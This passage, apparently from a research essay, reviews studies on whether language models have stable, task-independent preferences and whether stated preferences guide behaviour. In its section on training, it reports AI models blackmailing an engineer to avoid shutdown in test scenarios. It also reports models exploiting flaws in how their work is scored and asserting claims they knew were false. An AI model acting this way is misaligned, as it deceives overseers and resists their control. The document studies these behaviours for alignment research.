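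Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly changed sign with the wording, so averaging over wordings would remove much of the inconsistency. Many of Gemini's kept the same sign, and averaging would not remove them. A researcher who assumes a fixed utility function could treat GLM's gaps as noise but would need a separate explanation for Gemini's.

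Potash's records determine a correct probability for every question, so a model that works each one out from scratch will be coherent if it calculates well. The small gaps in the best models therefore don't show that these models hold fixed beliefs. A choice between a harbour view and a cheaper room has no correct answer to calculate, so better reasoning may do less to make a model's utilities consistent.

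## Whether a model's utilities survive a change of task

The tests so far changed the question or the menu, but the model's task was nearly always to answer a question. People mostly use models for other work, and a model that writes an article or an essay makes many choices along the way. Trhlik and colleagues studied whether a model's choices change with the task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

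### One choice inside five tasks

Each prompt began with a line that set the task. In four conditions, the task was to write a Reddit post, a news article, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). The prompt then gave two options and ended with an instruction to write the piece and state which option the model preferred. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, the model only had to compare the options. A fixed instruction forbade ties and refusals.

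The options in the utility experiment were 50 outcomes based on Mazeika and colleagues' list. The outcomes covered money and debt, human lives in seven regions, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. Under each task, Trhlik and colleagues asked about all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, then fitted a separate Thurstonian utility function for that task.

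### The broad ranking holds but neighbours change places

Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings from any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orders. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of tasks by more than chance could easily explain. The correlation was still high because most of the moves were short, and an outcome moved by 2.5 places on average.

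Five tasks form ten pairs, so each outcome has ten comparisons. Only 21.9% of all comparisons showed a significant change. Among outcomes with at least one significant change, an average of about 3.6 of the ten comparisons differed. If an outcome's utility differs in one task but is the same in the other four, four comparisons will differ, so a typical unstable outcome may have one task that differs from the rest, rather than a different utility in every task.

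World events moved least, by 1.4 places on average, while animals moved by 3.1 and human lives by 2.9. Some of the movement in human lives may come from near-ties. The outcomes were one death averted, or one healthy year of life added, in each of the seven regions. A model that values lives equally everywhere would give almost the same utility to averting a death in any of them, so a small shift would be enough to reorder the regions.

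Other changes in ranking are harder to dismiss. When Claude wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when it wrote a vlog script, and for none in the other three tasks. When it wrote Reddit posts, it ranked being in debt and a crash in the US housing market unusually high.

Claude and Qwen were the least stable models by this count, with 70% of outcomes changing rank, and the small Llama was the most stable, with 44%. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more coherent, since a model may become more consistent within each task while also adapting more closely to it. But five models are too few to establish a trend.

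### Comparing a new task with new wording

These results would mean little if just any change to the prompt had the same effect. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as which country has cooler people, and two objective ones, democracy and life expectancy. For the larger Llama, they also reworded the prompts and varied the temperature.

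| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |

They called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Changing the temperature therefore had no more effect than chance would, and three significant differences out of 30 are too few to show that rewording had one. Rewording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, while changing the task moved it by 1.03 places on the subjective traits.

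This is good evidence that the task matters more than small changes in wording, at least for this model's rankings of countries. Trhlik and colleagues didn't run either control on the utilities, where wording may matter more, as it did for GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives.

### Why a neutral prompt is also a context

Researchers often ask a model questions without giving it a task, hoping that it will then report its own preferences. Kerche and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o-mini millions of such questions about places and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North.

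When Trhlik and colleagues varied the task, all five models favoured the North more than on average under the neutral prompt, and less than on average in the vlog script. For the larger Llama, northern countries ranked 2.7 places above southern ones on subjective traits under the neutral prompt, but only 0.7 places above in the vlog. An audit that uses only bare questions will therefore tend to find more bias towards the North than one that covers several tasks.

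When a prompt names no task, the model still has to choose a tone, a reader and a purpose. Under the neutral prompt, the models wrote formal, essay-like comparisons and hedged more than under any other prompt. They usually named a winner in the last third of their reasoning, but around the middle when writing news articles. In the utility experiment, the neutral and Reddit rankings differed more than any other pair, by 3.5 places per outcome, compared with 1.9 for the school essay and vlog rankings.

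Models also often suspect that they are being tested, sometimes without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found this in Claude Opus 4.6 by translating its activations into text.

### What the factor of 2.47 measures

The study's most quotable number is that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47. To calculate it, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change from the current state" to zero under every task. For each pair of outcomes A and B, they then divided one utility by the other under each task t, and compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest:

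$$r_t = \left|\frac{\mu_{A,t}}{\mu_{B,t}}\right|, \qquad \text{shift} = \frac{\max_t r_t}{\min_t r_t}$$

The median shift ranged from 1.69 for the small Llama to 3.68 for Claude, and 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians.

Because the measure uses the two most extreme tasks, it grows as researchers add tasks. The typical shift between two tasks was 1.55. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, this implies a shift of about 2.5 among five tasks, which matches the study, and about 3.3 among ten.

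The measure also depends on the choice of zero. With "no change" at zero, the ratio compares how far A and B are from the status quo. The trouble is that models may value the status quo differently from task to task. Mistral, for instance, strongly disfavoured "no change" in Reddit posts. Suppose A is 3 units above "no change" and B is 1.5 units above it, and only the value of "no change" moves:

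| Value of "no change" | Utility of A | Utility of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Falls by 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Rises by 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The ratio changes by a factor of 2.5 between the last two rows, although the model would choose between A and B exactly as before.

Outcomes with utilities near zero cause the largest shifts. If B's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio falls to a third of its earlier value, but with a combined variance of 1, the model's chance of choosing B over "no change" would rise only from 54% to 62%. Utilities near zero probably explain why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 155 in Mistral. The measure also ignores signs, so it would not register B going from 0.5 above the status quo to 0.5 below it.

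The figure of 2.47 could also overstate or understate how much the earlier exchange rates depend on the task, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated those rates from curves fitted to several quantities. Trhlik and colleagues asked about only one death averted per region, so they couldn't fit such curves for lives. Suppose a death averted in Europe has a utility of 3.0 and one in South Asia 2.7, and the two values swap under another task. The ratio of the utilities goes from 1.11 to 0.90, which is a change by a factor of only 1.23. If both curves have a slope of 0.5, the quantity-based exchange rate goes from 1.8 to 0.55, a change by a factor of 3.3.

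Dividing by the utility of a large sum of money gives a more robust comparison, because that utility is unlikely to be close to zero. Measured against $1 million or $100 million, the value of a human life shifted by a median factor of about 1.9 across the five tasks and about 1.4 between two tasks. This measure still depends on how each model values "no change", but it is probably the better guide to how much these trade-offs shifted.

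Letting the models write before choosing seems to have enlarged the shifts. When Qwen had to answer immediately, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36, though 56% of outcomes still changed rank, down from 70%. In the country experiment, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the larger Llama, where 41 of 60 comparisons differed significantly, up from 22. So the task can affect a model's choices even without written reasoning.

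### Changed values or a changed guess about the user

When a model writes a Reddit post, it may value outcomes differently while writing, or its values may stay the same while it writes what it expects the user to want. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their study can't separate these explanations, and point out that the choices depend on context either way. In the second case, the model could still have a stable utility function, just as a ghostwriter can argue for different things for different clients without changing what she wants herself.

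Some of the tasks can lead to this kind of ghostwriting. A vlog script makes the model speak as the person on camera, which is close to giving it a persona. Several outcomes also use "you", as in "You owe someone $100". In a Reddit post, the person in debt could be the model or the imagined poster, so part of Claude's unusual ranking of debts may come from a change in who "you" refers to.

The task affected factual answers too. For democracy and life expectancy, 31% of comparisons between tasks showed significant differences, compared with 40% for the subjective traits. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether a model is writing an essay or a vlog, so the task must change something besides the model's values.

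A model may also knowingly write things it doesn't accept. In its 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false, if it judged the harm to be low. Instructions could likewise change what a model writes about its preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

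Looking inside the model might help, but it wouldn't settle the matter alone. Gilg and colleagues found a preference direction in Gemma, but its ranking changed with the character the model was playing. A researcher who reads such a direction while a model writes a Reddit post may therefore be measuring the imagined poster's values.

### Changing who asks and why

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview (system card, April 2026), it varied the question instead of the surrounding work. It showed the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and told it to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic then used these choices to give each task an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

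The standard prompt said that the choice was entirely up to the model. Other versions worded the question casually, added that other agents would do the leftover tasks, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Apart from the "most helpful" version, ratings from the different versions correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.89. The ranking was therefore fairly stable, considering that two of these versions asked about enjoyment or engagement rather than preference.

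The ranking by helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking by preference. The two questions have different meanings, so this isn't a failure of invariance. It is useful evidence on the ghostwriter problem, though, because the rankings should have agreed much better if the model had simply chosen whatever it thought would help users most. In one case it chose to develop an immersive art experience about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter, even though it described the filter as "more useful".

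In another experiment, the model chose between changes to its own situation, which it had suggested earlier, and helping someone or avoiding harm. Anthropic asked in four ways: plainly, in the name of its model welfare team, on behalf of future Claude models, and with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. When the question came from the welfare team, the model chose the change to its situation over saving a user several hours 83% of the time, but over sparing someone a minor harm only 12% of the time. A single ranking can explain both numbers if it puts avoiding minor harm first, changes to the model's situation second, and saving a user's time last. But Trhlik and colleagues, summarizing these tests, write that the preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how, so the 83% figure may not hold when someone other than the welfare team asks.

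Preferences also change between versions of a model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had a stronger preference for creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, and was somewhat more willing to put helping the user ahead of its own circumstances. Its responses repeatedly included requests for researchers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

Answers to such questions may be stable only because the model was trained on the questions themselves. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if Anthropic had trained it how to answer them. A model trained this way could give every interviewer the same answer and still choose differently while doing other work.

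### Whether training carries values into new contexts

If a single utility function guided everything a model does, training that changed the function in one setting should change the model's behaviour in every setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although its tests measured misbehaviour and not utilities. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

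Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training of this kind brought it to about 1%. But training so close to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits of other situations.

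Training carried over better with a different kind of example, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier examples, and the model also did better on an audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

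Some training changes something a model uses in many situations, while other training changes only its response to one kind of situation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model's behavior can also depend on the name it is given. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. They suggest that the model then stops acting as the character it learned in safety training and acts the way its earlier training data led it to expect AIs to act. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

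Good behaviour in training doesn't determine which values a model has learnt. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Researchers might have missed this if they had compared the models only on situations like those in the alignment training.

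### Three ways to read the results

The first reading is that a model has one utility function and the differences between tasks are noise. This fits the broad ranking, where the correlation is 0.96, but not the other results. Noise wouldn't make all five models lean towards the South in a vlog script, and varying the temperature had almost no effect. A defender of this reading could add a bias for each task, but that bias would have to differ between outcomes, and it would then account for most of what the study found.

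On the second reading, the task is one of the function's inputs, so the utility of outcome x is u(x, t) instead of u(x). The function is still fixed, just as a person can always prefer formal clothes at work and casual ones at home. This is consistent with the shared shifts between tasks, and also with Claude's greater sensitivity to the task if capable models adapt better to their work. But if every task can have its own utilities, the function will fit any choices, which is Shah's objection about describing outcomes too finely. This reading is informative only if it can be used to predict choices under a task that researchers haven't yet tried.

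On the third reading, the model constructs a valuation each time from whatever considerations the task raises. The models did reason differently between tasks, both in style and in when they reached a verdict, and Qwen's ratios shifted less when it couldn't reason first. But the broad ranking survived the change of task, so any construction must still draw on something stable.

An experiment could distinguish between the readings by testing a model on a new combination of task features. Suppose a model prefers outcome A to outcome B by 0.2 units when it writes a formal text in the third person, by 0.5 in a formal text in the first person, and by 0.8 in an informal text in the third person. Researchers then ask it for an informal text in the first person.

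| Reading | Predicted gap under the new task |
|---|---|
| One utility plus noise | About 0.5, the average of the other three |
| One utility with the task as an input | About 1.1, if the two features add up |
| A separate construction each time | No particular value |

The researchers would need many pairs of outcomes and would have to choose the features in advance. They should also run the new task twice to learn how well one run predicts another. If utilities that ignore the task predict the new choices as well as a second run does, the first reading is right. If only utilities that include the features predict them that well, the second reading is right. If neither predicts them nearly that well, even though the two runs agree, the model's valuations depend on something about that particular task that the features leave out, as in the third reading.

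A model that constructs its valuations by a regular method would pass the same test as one with a fixed function of outcome and task. Researchers could try to tell them apart by inserting the reasoning from a news article into a Reddit prompt just before the model chooses. If the choice follows the inserted reasoning, the model constructs its valuation from what it has just considered. If the choice still matches its usual Reddit ranking, the task affects the valuation more directly.

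## Whether elicited preferences guide what a model does

A model's answer to an A-or-B question may have no effect on anything else it does, however the model arrives at it. A person can rank twenty charities and never give money to any of them. A language model's answer is a single letter, and nothing in the softmax formula connects that letter to an essay the model writes later, so any connection has to come from training.

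Expected utility theory does predict what the connection should look like. Suppose a writer enters an essay competition, and outcome o will happen if she wins. Taking more care raises her chance of winning by Δp and costs her c in effort. The care is worth it if

$$\Delta p\,[u(o)-u(\text{nothing})] > c$$

If writing carefully raises her chance of getting an outcome by 5 percentage points and the effort lowers her utility by 0.05, she will write carefully for an outcome 2 units better than nothing, because the expected gain is 0.10. She won't for an outcome 0.2 units better, because the expected gain is 0.01. Someone who compared her essays could then tell which outcome she ranked higher.

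### Promising a model something it ranks highly

Zhou and Ackerman tried this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices well.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on why a computer system had failed, and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund one of these outcomes if the piece won a competition. In one example from Ackerman's forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the essay is about replacing street parking with bike lanes, and the prize is funding for a project to save 60 giant pandas.

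For each comparison, a model wrote one piece after a sponsor promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and another after the sponsor promised one from the bottom third. The prompts were otherwise identical. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice the difference.

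| Version tested | Compared with | Comparisons won, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, such as bioweapons research | No promised outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

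The instruction to try harder clearly helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-ranked outcomes clearly helped in none. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

### How much this result rules out

The 51.2% comes from 8,400 pairs, but the judges picked a winner in only 3,865 and tied on the rest. Even so, the average effect must be small. The top of the interval is a 53.6% win rate, which in a Thurstonian model implies a quality gap about an eighth as large as a 76.8% win rate does. An effect in one model on one task would be easier to miss. Each combination of model and task had about 138 decided comparisons, so a model would have had to win about 64% of them to pass a significance threshold corrected for 28 tests.

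Comparing high-ranked outcomes with low-ranked ones is also a weak test, because a model that loses nothing by taking care should do so for any outcome that is better than nothing. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving one person or one jellyfish, so the formula predicts equal quality. But Zhou and Ackerman also ran a competition with no promised outcome, and models wrote no better when winning would save 1,000 people than when nothing was promised. They could have improved, because they wrote better when told to.

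There is weak evidence of an effect at the bottom of the rankings. When Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by utility gap, the group with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Ackerman attributes this to the policies. Models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, but no better than usual for policies they ranked high. The formula predicts worse writing when an outcome is worse than nothing, because the writer would rather lose. Training that makes models wary of certain topics could have the same effect.

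The models may not have believed in the sponsor, as one commenter on the forum post suggested. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes lowered quality even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. That shows the models noticed the outcome, but a mention of bioweapons could make a model's writing more guarded even if it thought the competition was invented. Ackerman's better reply is that when the models reasoned first, they seemed to believe the promise much more often than they expressed suspicion, although models can suspect a test without saying so.

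Writing quality may also be a poor test of preference, because developers train models to do every task well, whoever benefits. A surgeon can have political views and still operate equally well on supporters of both parties. The instruction to try harder may have worked as a request for a certain style, since it made the essays about 17 words longer and their vocabulary rarer. Its effect doesn't show that a model would improve its writing unprompted to bring about something it wants.

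Standard tests of science, maths and coding weren't more revealing. Even the strongest appeal Ackerman could devise didn't raise scores on them, so a promised outcome had little chance of doing so. The experiment also didn't offer the models anything for themselves, such as protection from being shut down, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

They conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a preference will work as an incentive, and their results support this. Ackerman also suggests that undesirable preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern. This is harder to accept, because a preference could affect people without making a model try harder, for instance by changing the advice it gives.

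### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences predict their advice. They had five unnamed models from two developers rank 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models then helped a simulated user with tasks involving the same recipients.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
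|---|---|
| Advising which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for low-ranked recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for favoured recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
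| Research and hacking tasks that would earn money for a recipient | No clear relation in any model |

The first result is less surprising than it looks, because asking a model "which should I donate to?" is close to asking "which do you prefer?". The models were also told that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues accept that this may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. The advice may therefore mostly restate the models' preference ranking, though it could still affect where people donate if they follow it.

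The refusals are more informative because they occur without the model being asked how much it likes anyone. But the refusals and the ranking could have a common cause. For example, training that makes a model wary of controversial organizations could lead it to rank them low and hesitate to discuss them. Slama and colleagues point out that their correlations don't establish causation.

On the reading questions, the model with the clearest effect was 88.9% accurate for the recipients it liked least and 89.5% accurate for those it liked most. The correlation between its accuracy and its preferences was still high, at 0.64, because each recipient's score is an average over thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise. Zhou and Ackerman would probably have missed an effect this small on writing quality. The research and hacking tasks were a weaker test, with only ten recipients and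 five attempts per task for each recipient.

Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects on performance were so small. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences, in which case they could reappear when being helpful gives no clear guidance. Or the preferences may be associations picked up from training data that were always too weak to affect much.

### Other comparisons between answers and actions

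Games avoid the problem with writing quality, because a player reveals preferences through its moves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off questions with those estimated from strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff in the questions than in the games. The same was true of the environment, which every model weighted highly in the questions and much less in the games. But a player's moves also depend on what it expects its partner to do, so wrong assumptions about those expectations could look like a difference in preferences.

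*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closer match. Models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and their ratings correlated strongly with their effort and performance. When a commenter raised this study, Ackerman replied that a model's rating of a task may partly predict how well it will do. Someone who is good at chess and bad at tennis may feel more motivated to play chess and also play it better, without the motivation causing the better play. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the promised outcome.

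Models may also fail to follow the principles they endorse. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, then gave them specific choices that tested the same principles. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had the models choose "she" or "he" to complete a sentence about a nurse or an engineer.

They measured the gap as the difference between two probabilities:

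$$D = |P(\text{principle}\mid\text{specific case}) - P(\text{principle})|$$

If a model endorses a principle in nine out of ten paraphrases of the general question but follows it in only half of the specific cases, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. D can't be negative, so random variation in the answers tends to increase it. In some pairs, the general and specific questions also test different things. One general question asks whether people generally put looks before money when choosing a partner. The specific version tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks which of two women he likes. A model could answer that most people choose by looks and have Peter choose by income without contradicting itself.

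### Recovering preferences that researchers have put there

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true utilities, so when elicitation finds no stable preferences, it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the model has none. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and then trying to recover them.

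They gave each of 100 characters made-up preferences about one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ on five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always picks the option with the higher weighted total.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size. A condo that scores 0.9 on ceilings and 0.5 on size gets 72 − 20 = 52 from these two attributes, and one that scores 0.4 on ceilings and 0.1 on size gets 32 − 4 = 28. If the condos are otherwise the same, he chooses the first.

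The models trained on 50 choices for each character but never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
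| Weights estimated from choices and weights the model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models couldn't have relied on common sense alone to report the weights, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Versions of the models without the preference training gave reports that were almost unrelated to the learned weights. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

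When a model has stable preference weights, its choices can reveal them fairly accurately and its own reports can reveal them in part. This makes it harder to blame the elicitation methods for every inconsistency in ordinary models. But Plunkett and colleagues tested the weights with the same kind of question they had used in training. They didn't test whether the weights also guide the model in other tasks, such as whether it would mention high ceilings when writing to an estate agent as Macbeth. Buchanan and Foster also used the same kind of question to train and test Llama's attitudes to risk.

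Training on accurate reports also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose tastes the researchers hadn't set. The correlation between the weights the models reported and those estimated from their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to state them without examining how they choose.

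### Why changing a representation tells us more than reading it

If a model likes maths problems, a linear probe that recognizes maths will predict many of its choices without detecting how much the model values anything. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on the Gemma experiments, tests for this by leaving one topic at a time out of the training data. The probe's predictions for the missing topics still had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's utilities. A probe trained on a separate program's summary of each task's text reached only 0.35, so the topic and wording of a task explain only part of the first probe's success.

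Even if a probe detects value, it may be reading a copy that has no effect on the model's choice, in which case changing that copy would not change the choice.

Gilg and colleagues checked for this by steering two models (adding the probe's direction to their activations). Steering controlled almost every choice in Gemma but had no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for Gemma).

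Qwen's choices may still depend on the information, even though steering failed. Qwen uses only part of its network for each token, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that this may interfere with steering. The effect of steering also depends on the layer where it is applied. In Gemma, the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23 and had most of its effect between layers 17 and 26. In the early report, steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the test used pairs on which the model was already undecided.

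The best direction for reading a value may also be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose two activations are h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n, where v is the value of an option and n is the length of its description. The probe h₁ − h₂ reads the value perfectly. To steer along it, a researcher raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, which gives the model the activations of an option whose value is 2 units higher and whose description is 1 unit shorter. To change only the value, the researcher would have to change h₁ and leave h₂ as it was.

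*Represented but Not Used* (2026) proposes steering with changes of the second kind. The method learns how a model's activations differ between paired options of different value, and adds that difference instead of the probe's direction. The study compares the two approaches in agents that move around a grid or shop on a simulated website.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives another example of information that is easy to read from a model's activations but hard to use to control the model. Near the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could measure how decisively it favoured an action. But steering the activations at that point produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another case produced the other case's action 20.8%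 of the time. Changing the text of the reasoning had strong effects. These results fit the view that preferences are constructed in each decision, although according to the study, the failed interventions don't prove that the activations have no influence.

Researchers have also changed models' preferences using representations found without preference data. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of activations for each one. They then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people.

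The more an activity activated the "blissful" pattern, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71), and the reverse was true of the "hostile" pattern (−0.74). When the researchers added the blissful pattern to half of the activities, those activities gained an average of 212 Elo points, enough to raise an even chance of being preferred over another activity to about 77%. Adding the hostile pattern lowered their scores by 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the patterns that had best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most.

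These experiments show that the patterns can affect choices, but they don't necessarily show that the patterns change the model's preferences. Adding the hostile pattern to the words "tutor a student" might make the model interpret the activity as an unpleasant kind of tutoring, so that it applies the same preferences to what it treats as a different option. It is similarly difficult to separate beliefs from values in Savage's theory.

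Some of the effects extend beyond choices between two options. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail or exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In Gemma, the direction that Gilg and colleagues found can override the model's refusals of harmful requests. So representations that influence a model's stated preferences can also change its behaviour elsewhere, at least when researchers alter them directly. An ordinary prompt may not alter them enough to change that behaviour. For example, promising to save 1,000 people might barely affect such a representation while a model is writing an essay about bike lanes. The essay could then stay the same even if the representation controls the model's choices between options.

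## How each view reads a report of an AI's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues claim that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, which sounds like a prediction about its behavior. One commenter on the study listed three things a reader might take the claim to mean. When advising on a military conflict, GPT-4o might recommend sacrificing almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person. When comparing charities, it might value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones. If it ran a company whose work sometimes killed employees, it might accept ten times as many deaths among American staff as among Japanese staff. Researchers could test all three readings by simulating these situations and varying the nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues didn't do this, and the commenter thought their results were very little evidence for any of the three readings.

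### What ten to one predicts

On the fixed-utility view, the ratio measures something that GPT-4o brings to every decision, so it should reappear in all three situations, with some error. On the constructive view, the ratio describes only how GPT-4o answers when it must choose between two pieces of news about people saved from illness and reply immediately with a letter, so it may not reappear anywhere else.

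Suppose a donor asks GPT-4o to compare two charities. One saves a life in the United States for $4,000, and the other saves a life in Japan for $20,000. If GPT-4o has a stable utility function that values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should recommend the Japanese charity, which achieves the equivalent of saving an American life for $2,000. It should keep doing so until saving a life in Japan costs $40,000. If GPT-4o instead forms its preference from whatever the request brings up, it may compare only the two prices and recommend the American charity.

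| Situation | Ten to one measures a fixed utility | GPT-4o constructs each valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a donor | Recommends the Japanese charity until it costs ten times as much per life | Depends on what the request brings up |
| Decisions as an agent, such as setting a safety budget | Spends up to ten times as much to prevent a death in Japan | No particular ratio |
| Answers after reasoning | The same ratio from every wording, once reasoning has removed any bias | A ratio that can vary with the considerations the reasoning covers |

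The existing evidence counts against ten as a general ratio. The ratio shrank when a critic's prompt stated who would die, and Mazeika has said that reasoning also shrinks such ratios. When *Randomness, Not Representation* gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison between countries. A defender of the fixed-utility view could make a weaker claim, that GPT-4o favours Japanese lives by some unknown amount. From this, the donor could predict only that GPT-4o may favour the Japanese charity when the two cost about the same.

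The answers may also depend on what GPT-4o infers from each piece of news. The critic's example was a recovery from malaria, which is simply good news if the patient is Nigerian. If the patient caught malaria in the United States, where the disease is rare, the news may also be a sign of an outbreak. Someone who values both lives equally could therefore prefer the Nigerian news. Mazeika replied that the study's prompts referred to "terminal illness", which exists everywhere. That reduces the problem, but a model could still draw different conclusions about different countries.

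### The network, the assistant or the conversation

The name "GPT-4o" could refer to the trained network, to the assistant character it usually plays, or to that character in a single conversation.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters from its early training data, and that later training selects and refines one, the Assistant. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot is interacting with something like a character in a story that the network is writing. The paper leaves open whether the network also has some agency outside this character.

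In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He credits this entity with "quasi-desires", a term that leaves aside whether they are real desires. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) finds the question of what we talk to interesting but thinks it reaches a dead end.

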